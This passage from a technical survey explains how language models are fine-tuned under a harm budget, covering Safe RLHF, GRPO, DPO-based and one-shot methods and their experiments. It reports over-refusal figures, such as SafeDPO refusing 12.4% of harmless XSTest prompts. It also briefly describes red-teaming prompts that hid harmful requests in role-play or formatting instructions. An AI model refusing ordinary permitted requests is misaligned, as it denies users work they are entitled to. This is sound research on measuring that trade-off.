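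These guarantees can require a lot of computation. For the regularised method of Ding and colleagues, the bound on the number of iterations grows as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the permitted error in reward and constraint, so making the error ten times smaller may take a million times as many iterations. Lu and colleagues reduced the exponent to 3.5, so the same improvement may take about 3,200 times as many gradient evaluations. They also dropped a common assumption that an episode may start in any state. Their theorems cover finite tables of states and a simple class of policies built on fixed features, not transformers.

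### An optimistic method for language models

Li and colleagues adapted the optimistic method to RLHF with a KL penalty. Each iteration makes a provisional update of the policy and the multiplier, then goes back to the starting point and uses the provisional values to make the actual update. If the algorithm can choose any response distribution, the combined error in policy and multiplier after t iterations is at most a constant times ρ^(t−1), with ρ below 1. The proof assumes a strictly feasible policy, bounded scores and a reference model that gives every response a probability of at least p_min > 0. For a neural network, the proof also needs assumptions about how smoothly the policy depends on its weights and how accurate each update is. Training then converges only to a neighbourhood of the solution.

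In a toy problem with two responses and both step sizes set to 0.6, the optimistic method converged while ordinary updates kept oscillating, even with a KL penalty. A linear approximation near the solution shows that ordinary simultaneous updates would also converge there if the multiplier step size were below about 0.24. Optimism widens the range of settings that work.

The language-model experiment also does not show that optimism beats a carefully tuned multiplier, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose step sizes large enough to destabilise ordinary training. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset with about 27,000 training prompts, using the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF. The optimistic version met its safety constraint with competitive reward, and the ordinary version ended up less safe.

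The experiment also used a simpler algorithm than the theorem describes. The policy followed ordinary PPO-style updates, and only the multiplier's update, applied to log λ, was optimistic. Adding up the terms 2g_t − g_{t−1} over training gives the running total of violations plus the current violation, so the rule is very close to the proportional-integral control that Stooke and colleagues proposed in 2020, with equal proportional and integral gains.

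### Retraining the model for each multiplier

In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) present CAID, an algorithm that alternates between training the model and adjusting the multiplier λ instead of updating both simultaneously. Each round trains the model with λ fixed, measures the constraint and then adjusts λ. In their main experiment, CAID starts from the λ found by a one-shot method, which calculates it before any fine-tuning. Each round makes one pass through the training data, and they measure the constraint using 64 responses to each of 600 prompts.

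Their theory measures the cost of using a neural network by a parametrisation gap ν. For every possible policy, some setting of the weights must come within ν of it on every prompt, both in response probabilities and in KL divergence from the reference model. The duality gap is then at most

(M + β + M·‖λ‖₁)·ν

where M is the largest absolute score and ‖λ‖₁ again sums the multipliers of a slightly stricter problem. With M = 20, multipliers that sum to 1 and a negligible β, a ν of 0.01 permits a gap of 0.4 points. The bounds on the final policy's errors in reward and constraint shrink only with √ν, so making the network a hundred times more accurate improves the constraint bound tenfold.

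Zhang and colleagues tested CAID on the same Alpaca model and dataset. They set targets of 3 to 9 points, in one-point steps, for the minimum rise in average safety score over the reference model, and measured the rise on the dataset's test prompts. CAID came closer to the targets than the one-shot method, which tended to fall short of low targets and overshoot high ones. It also produced more helpful models at the same level of safety. At a target of 5, it reduced the number of responses scoring below −20 for safety.

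A second experiment fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B under 14 combinations of harmlessness and humour targets, and the resulting models generally met both targets or came close. Helpfulness rose by 1.11 points when both targets were 0.2 and fell by 0.02 when both were 1.

CAID's advantage likely comes from repeated measurement, which lets it correct for whatever the actual training run failed to achieve. The theory does not explain the advantage, since the one-shot method's error bounds are, if anything, simpler and tighter.

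### Which assumptions hold in practice

A developer can usually assume strict feasibility for one harm budget, because a model that refuses every doubtful request will normally stay below it. With several constraints, a single policy must satisfy all of them with room to spare, and the developer should check that such a policy exists. Bounded scores are easy to ensure, because a program can clip them.

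A language model gives every token some probability, so the full-support assumption holds unless the developer filters out unlikely tokens. But p_min refers to entire responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the least likely 100-token response has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁴⁵⁰. The residual error in the theorem for neural networks depends on p_min, so the guarantee may be too weak to be useful in practice.

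Other assumptions fail or are impossible to check. A few PPO steps, or one pass through the data, do not find the best policy for a given multiplier, and nobody can measure how far the result is from it. Nobody can measure ν for a large model either. Zhang and colleagues argue that it should be small because large networks can approximate almost any function, but training may not find suitable weights. Costs are also estimates, and generating 64 responses per prompt does not make up for sampling only 600 prompts.

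Every theorem here also concerns the training distribution. In a CMDP, the best policy can depend on the distribution of starting states. If the share of hazardous prompts in the chat example doubles to 20%, a policy that complies with a fifth of them has an average cost of 0.04, twice the budget. Meeting the budget would require 10% compliance and a multiplier λ of about 8.2, but λ stopped changing when training ended.

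## How is a language model fine-tuned under a harm budget?

To fine-tune a language model under a harm budget, developers first train two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for harm. Reinforcement learning then raises the average helpfulness score while a Lagrange multiplier pushes the average harm score down to a chosen limit. Dai and colleagues introduced this method, called Safe RLHF, in October 2023. Researchers still build on its objective, which *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the standard one for constrained RLHF.

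### Separate labels for help and harm

In ordinary RLHF, an annotator who compares two responses gives a single verdict, and so has to weigh helpfulness against harm. Dai and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A full answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. Their annotators recorded separate judgements of helpfulness and harm.

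The annotators first labelled each question-answer pair as safe or unsafe. A pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violation, financial crime, self-harm and child abuse. The annotators then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Each prompt had three to six responses, which gave three to 15 pairs of responses to learn from.

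Annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

### A cost model with a fixed zero

The reward model uses the Bradley-Terry loss described earlier. The cost model C uses the same loss for harm rankings and adds two terms for the safety labels. For a pair in which y_w is the more harmful response, the loss is

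−log σ( C(x, y_w) − C(x, y_l) ) − log σ( s_w·C(x, y_w) ) − log σ( s_l·C(x, y_l) )

where s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term leaves the zero point open, and the other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it.

Suppose the cost model gives a harmful response a score of 3 and a safe one a score of 1. The ranking is right, so the first term is only 0.13, but the safe response should score below zero, so the total loss is 1.49. Lowering both scores by 2 leaves the first term unchanged and cuts the total to 0.75.

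Dai and colleagues justify the extra terms by imagining a response on the border between safe and unsafe, with a score of zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with score C is more harmful than this imaginary one with probability σ(C). A response that scores 3 therefore has a 95% chance of being unsafe, and one that scores −3 has a 5% chance.

The rankings matter as well as the labels. When the researchers used the raw output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less, probably because rankings also show which of two unsafe responses is worse, so the policy can learn from becoming less harmful before it becomes safe. The second and third cost models matched the human safety label on about 85% of test responses, so the budget applies to an imperfect measure of harm.

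### From every response to the average response

Dai and colleagues begin with a hard constraint. Their equation 9 maximises expected reward subject to

C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y the model generates

They then replace it, in equation 10, with a limit on the average:

E[ C(x, y) ] + m ≤ 0

Their reason is that guaranteeing the safety of all possible responses is "not straightforward using RL methods". A normal language model also can't satisfy the first version literally, because it gives every possible text some probability, including harmful texts. An average has the same form as the reward objective, so a program can estimate it from sampled responses and apply a multiplier to it. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the average constraint as a relaxation, since it allows very safe responses to offset harmful ones.

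The offset m makes the budget stricter by setting the limit on average cost to −m. (The original paper writes m as d, with the opposite sign to the budget d in a general CMDP.) The researchers set the budget to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. A model could meet a budget of 0 by scoring +3 on half of its responses and −3 on the other half. If every response scored −3, each would have about a 5% chance of being harmful.

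They introduced m to control the probability of harmful responses, but a budget of −3 does not set that probability because real scores vary around their average. Each round also used a newly trained cost model, so −3 may not represent the same amount of harm in the second round as in the third.

### The policy and multiplier updates

Training follows the PPO-Lagrangian pattern, with the combined objective divided by 1 + λ. Dai and colleagues had to decide where to put the KL penalty, because dividing by 1 + λ would otherwise change its strength. They gave half of it to the reward and half to the cost. If k is the logarithm of the ratio between the trained policy's probability and the reference policy's, the combined score is

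[ r − (β/2)k − λ( c + (β/2)k ) ] / (1 + λ) = (r − λc) / (1 + λ) − (β/2)k

The penalty has a weight of β/2 for any λ. If all of it had been applied to the reward, its weight would have been β/(1 + λ), and increasing λ would have weakened the constraint keeping the policy close to the reference model. Another loss term trains the model on ordinary instruction data at the same time.

The multiplier responds to a moving average of the cost model's scores. Averaging over recent batches smooths out noise, though it also adds some of the lag that makes multipliers overshoot. The update is

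ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·( average cost + m )

where α is the learning rate, 0.01 in the first round and 0.04 afterwards. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive without a separate rule, but it also makes a small multiplier slow to recover. If average cost is 5 points over budget and α is 0.04, one update raises λ from 1 to 1.22, but from 0.1 only to 0.102. A multiplier that has shrunk to 0.1 during a safe stretch would need roughly 45 such updates to get back to 1.

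The method also takes a lot of memory and computation because, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* points out, developers must train a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-answer pairs, partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts. They ran three rounds of collecting and labelling new responses, training new reward and cost models, and fine-tuning the policy. Each round's final model became the reference policy for the next, so the KL penalty limited how far the model moved in each round but not its total distance from Alpaca.

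The first round used prompts mainly from public safety datasets. From the second round on, researchers red-teamed the current model, meaning they attacked it to find new weaknesses, and added the prompts that exposed them. Some of these prompts asked the model to play a role or to list the advantages of something harmful. Others hid the harmful request in a formatting instruction. One asked for a Python program that judged government officials by race. The first-round model wrote the program, but the third-round model refused.

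On the evaluation prompts, human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The researchers also had judges compare models in pairs and converted the results to scores using Elo, the chess rating system. With human judges, the final model scored 364 points higher than Alpaca on helpfulness and 238 higher on harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268. On the usual Elo scale, the human-judged gains correspond to expected win rates against Alpaca of about 89% on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

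These results compare the model before and after the whole process. Between rounds, the researchers changed the prompts, the preference data, both scoring models and the budget, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the multiplier.

The evaluation prompts also resembled the training prompts. Some were written for the same 14 harm categories that the annotators used, some came from public datasets, and the rest were 10% of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. Dai and colleagues state that they excluded the public prompts from training, but do not say whether they also excluded the red-team prompts. Even if they did, the same red-teaming campaigns had produced training prompts with the same kinds of attack. The 2.45% figure therefore measures harm on familiar types of request. It is weak evidence about new attacks on the final model, and no evidence about longer conversations, since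 the method handled only single exchanges.

### Does an adaptive multiplier beat a fixed one?

Dai and colleagues also trained models with a fixed penalty, using the reward R − νC with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each model with Alpaca for helpfulness and harmlessness. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as Safe RLHF. The researchers concluded that a fixed weight can't balance the two goals as effectively as one that changes during training.

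Seven weights are too few to establish this. In the earlier worked example, a fixed weight equal to the correct multiplier, 7.39, meets the budget exactly. A weight of 5 produces 73% compliance with hazardous prompts and a weight of 10 produces 1.8%, so testing only those two would suggest that fixed penalties are always too weak or too strong. Dai and colleagues tested no weights between 2 and 5, and they don't report how much results varied across repeated runs.

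The largest fixed weights may also have done worse because of how they scale the objective. R − 100C multiplies the cost term by 100 but leaves the KL penalty unchanged, so the penalty is much less effective at keeping the policy close to the reference model's fluent text. Safe RLHF avoids this by dividing by 1 + λ. If the fixed-weight runs used the formula as written, some of their failures came from a relatively weak KL penalty rather than from the lack of adaptation.

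Simulated robots provide a fairer test because researchers can do many more runs. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), the expanded version of the study described earlier, compares the best fixed multiplier with the adaptive rules. On a task that rewards circling, with a limit of 10, the fixed multiplier averaged a reward of 43.4, the ordinary adaptive rule 42.4 and the PID rule 41.3, all within budget. With a limit of 25, the PID rule had the highest average, 46.1, compared with 45.2 for the fixed multiplier. These gaps are small compared with the variation between runs.

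*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed weight differently from Dai and colleagues. It proposes a penalty of λ·max(0, J_C − d), which is zero once average cost is within budget. In the worked example, any weight above 7.39 then leads to the same 20% compliance if training finds the best policy, so the developer only has to choose a large enough weight. In the paper's tests, a reasonable λ was enough to keep safety high.

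The strongest argument for an adaptive multiplier is therefore that it requires fewer training runs, which matters more for language models because each run is so expensive. The Safe RLHF experiment supports that advantage, but it does not show that adaptation produces a better final model than a well-chosen fixed penalty.

### Extending the method to images

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to models that take both pictures and text. In existing safety datasets, the pictures hardly affected how dangerous a request was. On one such dataset, Qwen2-VL-7B gave unsafe answers to 4.0% of the prompts without the pictures and 10.8% with them. So the researchers first built a new dataset, BeaverTails-V, with about 32,000 prompts across 20 detailed harm categories. On this dataset, the rates were 3.6% without the pictures and 27.6% with them.

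Safe-or-unsafe labels were also unreliable because annotators looked at different parts of the same picture, so Ji and colleagues used a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. Negative scores mark minor, moderate or severe harm. A plain refusal scores 0 or 1, and a response that also warns the user or explains the danger scores 2 or 3. Harm was harder to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 training pairs, the cost model ranked responses correctly 54.5% of the time, little better than chance, while the reward model reached 82.2%. With 30,000 pairs, the cost model reached 80.4%.

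Training was unstable, and ordinary multiplier updates could make the model collapse. The researchers responded with a cap:

λ ← the value of λ + α(J_C − b), moved into the range from 0 to ν_max if it falls outside

Here b is the cost budget and ν_max is the largest permitted multiplier, which Ji and colleagues call a "budget bound" although it limits the penalty rather than the cost. If meeting the budget requires a multiplier above this cap, training can't meet it. In the worked example, a cap of 5 would leave average cost at 0.073, more than three times the budget. In their plotted training run, λ rose quickly to the cap, stayed there for a while, oscillated while cost was near the budget, and finally fell to zero, so the cap seems to have been high enough.

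GPT-4o compared three fine-tuned models with their original versions on five benchmarks. The table gives the average win rates, where 50% means no improvement.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 70.7% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 66.7% | 67.1% |

The paper's gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness appear to be relative to the 50% baseline, which would make the win rates about 67%. They do not mean that harmful responses fell by a third. Win rates also can't show whether average cost stayed within budget on each benchmark.

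Training for safety alone sometimes produced much safer models than training under a harm budget. On BeaverTails-V, LLaVA-1.5 won 95.7% of safety comparisons after PPO with only a safety objective, and 57.9% after Safe RLHF-V, which uses a budget. A gap is expected because training under a budget stops pushing for safety once the model meets the target, so the choice of target matters a great deal.

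Ji and colleagues also compared fixed and adaptive multipliers on Qwen2-VL-7B. Results with a fixed multiplier depended strongly on its value, and extreme values produced gibberish. When the multiplier was adaptive, win rates for both qualities stayed near 70% from every starting value. They acknowledge that a carefully chosen fixed multiplier might do well, so here too the demonstrated benefit of an adaptive multiplier is that it needs less tuning.

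### What frontier laboratories have published

No company that trains the most capable models appears to have reported training a released model with a harm budget and a learned multiplier. Their published accounts of safety training describe other ways of balancing help against harm. Companies disclose only part of their methods, so some may use this one privately.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's training of GPT-5 in terms of a constraint, maximising helpfulness within the limits of a safety policy. Two models score each response from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness h and one for safety s, and the reward is h·s. A detailed answer with h = 1 and s = 0.3 gets a reward of 0.3, while a general answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6. A severe violation gets no reward, however helpful it is.

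This penalises each response separately, so a safe response cannot offset a harmful one, as it can under an average budget. But the reward includes no target for how often the model may break the policy, and training does not adjust a penalty to reach one. In a controlled comparison on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, Yuan and colleagues found that the new training produced safer responses than refusal training when the user's intent was unclear. On plainly malicious prompts, the two methods were about equally safe, but the new training's safe responses were more helpful by over one point on a four-point scale.

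In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta (2024) came closer to a constrained problem but deliberately left out the multiplier because it needs tuning, particularly when there are many constraints. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.0 model with a method called CGPO. Formally, CGPO requires every response to satisfy all the constraints for its task, such as being safe or giving the correct answer to a mathematics problem. Automated judges mark each sampled response as passing or failing, and training favours high-reward responses that pass.

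They tested three ways of updating the policy, with these results on their safety benchmarks:

| Model | Safety violations | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3% | 16% |
| Ordinary PPO | 3% | 12% |
| CGPO, policy gradient | 5% | 4% |
| CGPO, reward ranking | 2% | 12% |
| CGPO, preference optimisation | 1% | 24% |

None of the versions met the formal requirement of zero violations, and the policy-gradient version broke the safety rules more often than the model it started from. The balance between violations and needless refusals depended on the algorithm. With a harm budget, a developer could at least state the intended average harm in advance.

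The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, treats safety as one task among many, with a fixed 5% weight in the training mixture. The safety prompts range from harmless to harmful, so that training discourages both harmful answers and needless refusals. When Reflection enlarged the model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters with the same data and recipe, needless refusals fell by 48.7%, but the pass rate on harmful requests also fell by 3.1%. A fixed weight does not hold harm constant when the model changes, whereas a Lagrange multiplier would rise if measured harm went over budget.

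## How do methods other than PPO enforce the same constraint?

PPO-Lagrangian needs a value network to estimate expected reward and cost. For a language model, this can mean training a second network as large as the policy. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that avoids the value network. Other methods calculate the multiplier in advance or replace reinforcement learning with supervised training on pairs of responses. Most of these alternatives keep the budget on average cost, but SafeDPO aims to enforce a limit on every response.

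### GRPO and the order of normalisation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of response i is

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

where the mean and standard deviation cover only that group. The policy update then works much as in PPO.

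Girgis and colleagues add budgets to GRPO. Each of their costs is 1 if a response or episode breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so a budget of 0.01 allows violations in 1% of cases. The obvious way to include the costs is to combine the signals first, as S = R − λ₁C₁ − λ₂C₂, and then normalise S. Write Z for a signal after normalisation, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ for its original standard deviation in the group. Since R_i − mean of R equals σ_R·Z_R, and likewise for the costs, the advantage becomes

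A = (σ_R/σ_S)·Z_R − (λ₁σ₁/σ_S)·Z₁ − (λ₂σ₂/σ_S)·Z₂

The brackets are the effective weights. All of them share the denominator σ_S, which itself depends on both multipliers. Take a group of four responses:

| Response | Reward | Harm cost | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The standard deviations are 2 for reward and 0.5 for each cost. With both multipliers at 1, σ_S is 2.12. If the harm multiplier rises to 4, σ_S rises to 2.87 and every weight changes:

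| Harm multiplier | Privacy multiplier | Reward weight | Harm weight | Privacy weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.17 |

The privacy weight falls by a quarter even though the privacy multiplier has not changed. Within this group, the larger denominator shrinks all three terms by the same proportion, but other prompts have different denominators. When every response to a prompt is harmless, the harm multiplier does not affect σ_S, so raising the harm multiplier shifts the balance of learning between prompts.

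The remedy is to normalise each signal separately and combine them afterwards:

A = Z_R − λ₁Z₁ − λ₂Z₂

Constrained GRPO also scales the weights, including the reward's, to add up to 1. Raising one multiplier therefore still reduces the weights of the other signals, but the reduction no longer depends on a denominator that varies from group to group.

In the earlier chat-model example, suppose half of a group of responses comply with a hazardous prompt and half refuse. If training combines the signals before normalising, compliance scores 10 − λ and refusal scores 4. After normalisation, compliant responses have an advantage of +1 for every λ below 6 and −1 for every λ above it, so raising λ has no effect until it passes 6, when the update reverses at full strength. If training normalises each signal first, the advantage of compliant responses is 1 − λ, which changes gradually. It changes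 sign at λ = 1 rather than 6, so λ is no longer a penalty in the original reward units. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian.

### Constrained GRPO in a gridworld and on mathematics problems

Girgis and colleagues first compared the two orders in a 10 × 10 grid where an agent had to reach a goal. A fifth of the squares were lava, and the agent's battery lost 5% of its charge at every step unless the agent stood still to recharge. The budgets allowed a 1% rate each for stepping on lava and for letting the battery fall below 10%.

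Both versions kept violation rates low. When training combined the signals before normalising them, both rates dropped almost to zero early on and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. When it normalised the signals first, the rates rose towards the permitted 1%, results varied less across five runs, and the final policy performed better. Combining first made the agent needlessly cautious here, but in the researchers' driving test it left a constraint unmet even with its multiplier near the maximum.

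The caution probably arises because early episodes often fail. If no episode in a group reaches the goal, all the rewards are zero and the combined scores differ only in cost. Dividing by their standard deviation then cancels the overall size of the multipliers, so tiny penalties affect the update as much as large ones. In a separate test with fixed weights, a lava weight of just 0.01 reduced lava visits almost to the minimum.

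The second experiment trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The reward favoured short answers, and the constraints covered correctness, use of the required format and giving a valid integer. The researchers set a lower correctness target for smaller models because an unattainable target can stall training on everything else. The table gives correctness on test problems, with average length in tokens in brackets.

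| Model | Target | PPO-Lagrangian | GRPO, combine first | GRPO, normalise first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 75% | 60.4% (347) | 64.0% (247) | 71.2% (293) |
| 3B | 90% | 64.2% (753) | 75.1% (335) | 80.2% (350) |
| 7B | 95% | 89.1% (328) | 73.1% (120) | 88.7% (257) |

Normalising first gave more correct answers than combining first at every size. At 7B, PPO-Lagrangian was 0.4 points more accurate than GRPO, though its answers were 28% longer. That gap comes from one comparison and is too small to rank the two methods. The reason to choose GRPO at this size is that it needs no value network.

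Girgis and colleagues also tested GDPO, a GRPO variant that normalises first but does not learn multipliers. At 7B, its answers were very short, averaging 127 tokens, but only 76.8% were correct.

Constrained GRPO met all the correctness targets on the training problems. On the test problems, it fell short by 3.8 points at 1.5B, 9.8 at 3B and 6.3 at 7B. The training and test problems come from the same collection, so the shortfall appeared without any deliberate change of subject or difficulty.

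*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) proposes another primal-dual version of GRPO for safety, but its language-model experiments test the consistency of answers rather than safety.

### Calculating the multiplier before training

GRPO still has to generate new responses throughout training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, avoid this by calculating λ first and then training the model once. With a KL penalty, the closed-form policy given earlier turns the dual function into

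D(λ) = β·E_x[ log E_ref[ exp( (r − λ(c − d)) / β ) ] ]

where E_x averages over prompts and E_ref over the reference model's responses. A program can therefore estimate D(λ) from one batch of scored reference responses, without training anything. D is convex, with one unknown per constraint, so standard methods find its minimum quickly.

The slope of D is d minus the average cost of the policy that training with λ would produce. The program estimates this cost by weighting each reference response in proportion to exp((r − λc)/β). In the chat example the slope is 0.02 − 0.1·σ(6 − λ), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The slope is zero at λ = 7.39, which the multiplier rule took several rounds of training to approach.

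The remaining task is ordinary fine-tuning on the fixed score r − λc. Huang and colleagues use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reinforcement learning. DPO rearranges the closed form to write a response's score as β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in a comparison between two responses to the same prompt, which leaves the loss

−log σ( β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) )

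Here y_w is again the preferred response. Nobody has labelled which response is better under r − λc, so the program generates the labels using the Bradley-Terry probabilities for that score.

Huang and colleagues require the new model's average safety score to exceed the reference model's by a margin b. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the difference between the two averages, so the safety model needs no fixed zero point. But if the reference model is very harmful, the new model may still be harmful even after a large improvement.

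They tested the method on the Alpaca model and dataset used in several earlier experiments, estimating λ from 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They then trained models with eight values of λ and measured the improvement in safety. The predicted improvement fell within the 95% confidence interval of the measured improvement for six models, and the other two were safer than predicted. At the three strictest margins, the middle of the interval was 0.1 to 0.2 points below the prediction. In the CAID experiments described earlier, the one-shot method tended to overshoot strict targets instead, so the direction of its error may depend on the training set-up.

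Each model took about 15 hours on one 48-gigabyte A6000 processor. Huang and colleagues estimate that this is at least 25% less than earlier constrained methods needed on more powerful hardware, but they did not run those methods on the same machine.

With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the calculation gave too large a λ, especially for strict margins. In the chat example, if the program samples only two responses to each hazardous prompt, both will comply in a quarter of cases, and no reweighting can turn them into a refusal. Estimated compliance therefore never falls below 25%, and no λ appears to meet the 20% limit. With four responses per prompt, the calculation gives λ ≈ 7.9, which would cut actual compliance to about 13%. Sampling more prompts would not correct this error.

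A second version of the method, PeCAN, does not use separate reward and safety models. It trains one model with DPO on helpfulness preferences and another on safety preferences, and uses their log-probabilities as scores. PeCAN did slightly worse in comparisons judged by GPT-4, partly because these scores predicted human preferences less reliably. Huang and colleagues did not test whether it met its safety constraint.

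### Constrained and primal-dual DPO

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) still alternates between training the model and adjusting λ, but replaces PPO with DPO. The method, C-DPO, scores every response in a preference dataset once for reward r and cost c. It relabels the pairs according to r − λc, using the current λ, and trains a model on them. It then samples from that model to measure its cost, and adjusts λ. Finally, it returns the model with the highest reward among those within the cost budget.

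The method fits on a single 40 GB A100 GPU, but it still needs reward and cost models and a full DPO run for each value of λ. The theory assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists and that there is enough relabelled data for DPO to recover the combined score exactly.

The researchers tested C-DPO with a budget of zero, using 2,000 prompts and five responses to each:

| Model | Average reward | Average cost | Spread of cost |
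|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness alone | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 |

At λ = 0.4, C-DPO met the budget by a narrow margin. If the spread is a standard deviation, the uncertainty in the average could be as large as 0.37, so a different sample of prompts might put this model slightly over budget. C-DPO's higher reward than Safe RLHF is weak evidence that its algorithm is better, because the Safe RLHF model started from a different base model and ended up far below the budget, where lower reward is expected.

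*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* reduces the number of trained models from three to two. It first trains a model π_r with DPO on helpfulness preferences. The log-probabilities of π_r then stand in for a reward model. For a fixed λ, the closed form gives the cost of a response as

c(y) = (β/λ)·[ log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ] + a term that depends only on the prompt

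Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry loss for harm rankings lets the program train the final policy π directly on those rankings, without a separate cost model.

To update the multiplier λ, the algorithm asks people whether newly generated responses are safe. Its convergence theorem assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists and that λ has a known upper limit. The bound on excess cost shrinks with more rounds, labels and cost estimates, provided the preference data cover the relevant responses well. The bound applies to a policy drawn at random from all the rounds, so it has the same drawback as the average guarantees described earlier.

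In practice, the researchers avoided the expense of new human labels by fixing λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. These versions have no mechanism for meeting a chosen budget. Another version started from the λ = 2 model and adjusted λ using a released cost model. This improved results with less than an hour of extra training, but it brought back the third model. On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, the new models beat most other DPO-based methods in average helpfulness and harmlessness, but did worse than the final Safe RLHF model. The researchers present this as a tradeoff for using less memory.

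### SafeDPO: a hard constraint without a multiplier

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, return to the hard constraint on every response, which Safe RLHF relaxed. In theory, giving each unsafe response a reward of minus infinity enforces this. Any safe response then beats any unsafe one, however helpful the unsafe one is. The program can apply that rule to ordinary helpfulness preferences using only safe-or-unsafe labels:

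- If the preferred response is safe, it keeps the pair.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, it swaps them.
- If both are unsafe, it discards the pair.

DPO then trains the model on the edited pairs in a single stage, with no multiplier, reward model or cost model. An optional margin pushes safe and unsafe responses further apart without changing the theoretical optimum. The proof assumes that the safety labels are correct and that the reference model gives safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt.

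The theoretical optimum gives unsafe responses zero probability, but a trained network only approaches it. About 97% of SafeDPO's test responses were safe according to a cost model, and the figure stayed between 95.5% and 97.9% for models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated 100% safe. Five human annotators judged two responses to each of 100 questions and gave these average scores:

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness |
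|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.430 | 0.868 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

By human judgement, then, SafeDPO matched Safe RLHF with much simpler training, and neither eliminated unsafe responses.

The two methods differed more on XSTest, a benchmark of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones, some of which sound dangerous. SafeDPO responded safely to all of the unsafe prompts but fully or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless ones. Safe RLHF responded safely to 84.5% of the unsafe prompts and refused 3.2% of the harmless ones. SafeDPO has no budget that a developer could adjust to get a result between these two.

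When pairs with an unsafe winner were removed and none were swapped, only 26.5% of answers to the unsafe XSTest prompts were safe. Filtering stops the data from rewarding unsafe answers, but it also discards the pairs in which a safe answer should beat a more helpful unsafe one.

### Guarantees from a fixed set of preferences

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) analyses how many preference labels a constraint needs. Its example maximises usefulness to one group while keeping average benefit to a second, protected group above a minimum. The algorithm estimates both groups' scores from a fixed dataset and then optimises only the multiplier, because the closed form gives the policy.

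They bound the error in a policy's average score with high probability. If the estimated benefit to the protected group exceeds the minimum by more than this bound, the policy is feasible. The same calculation can confirm from the data that a strictly feasible policy exists, which other methods assume.

The proof assumes that each score is a weighted sum of known features, that the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, and that the preference data can distinguish between different weights. It also assumes that averages over all responses can be computed exactly, which is realistic for a short list of candidate answers but not for free text.

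The number of labels needed grows quickly with the largest possible score, B. The main error term is proportional to

(2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)) / √N

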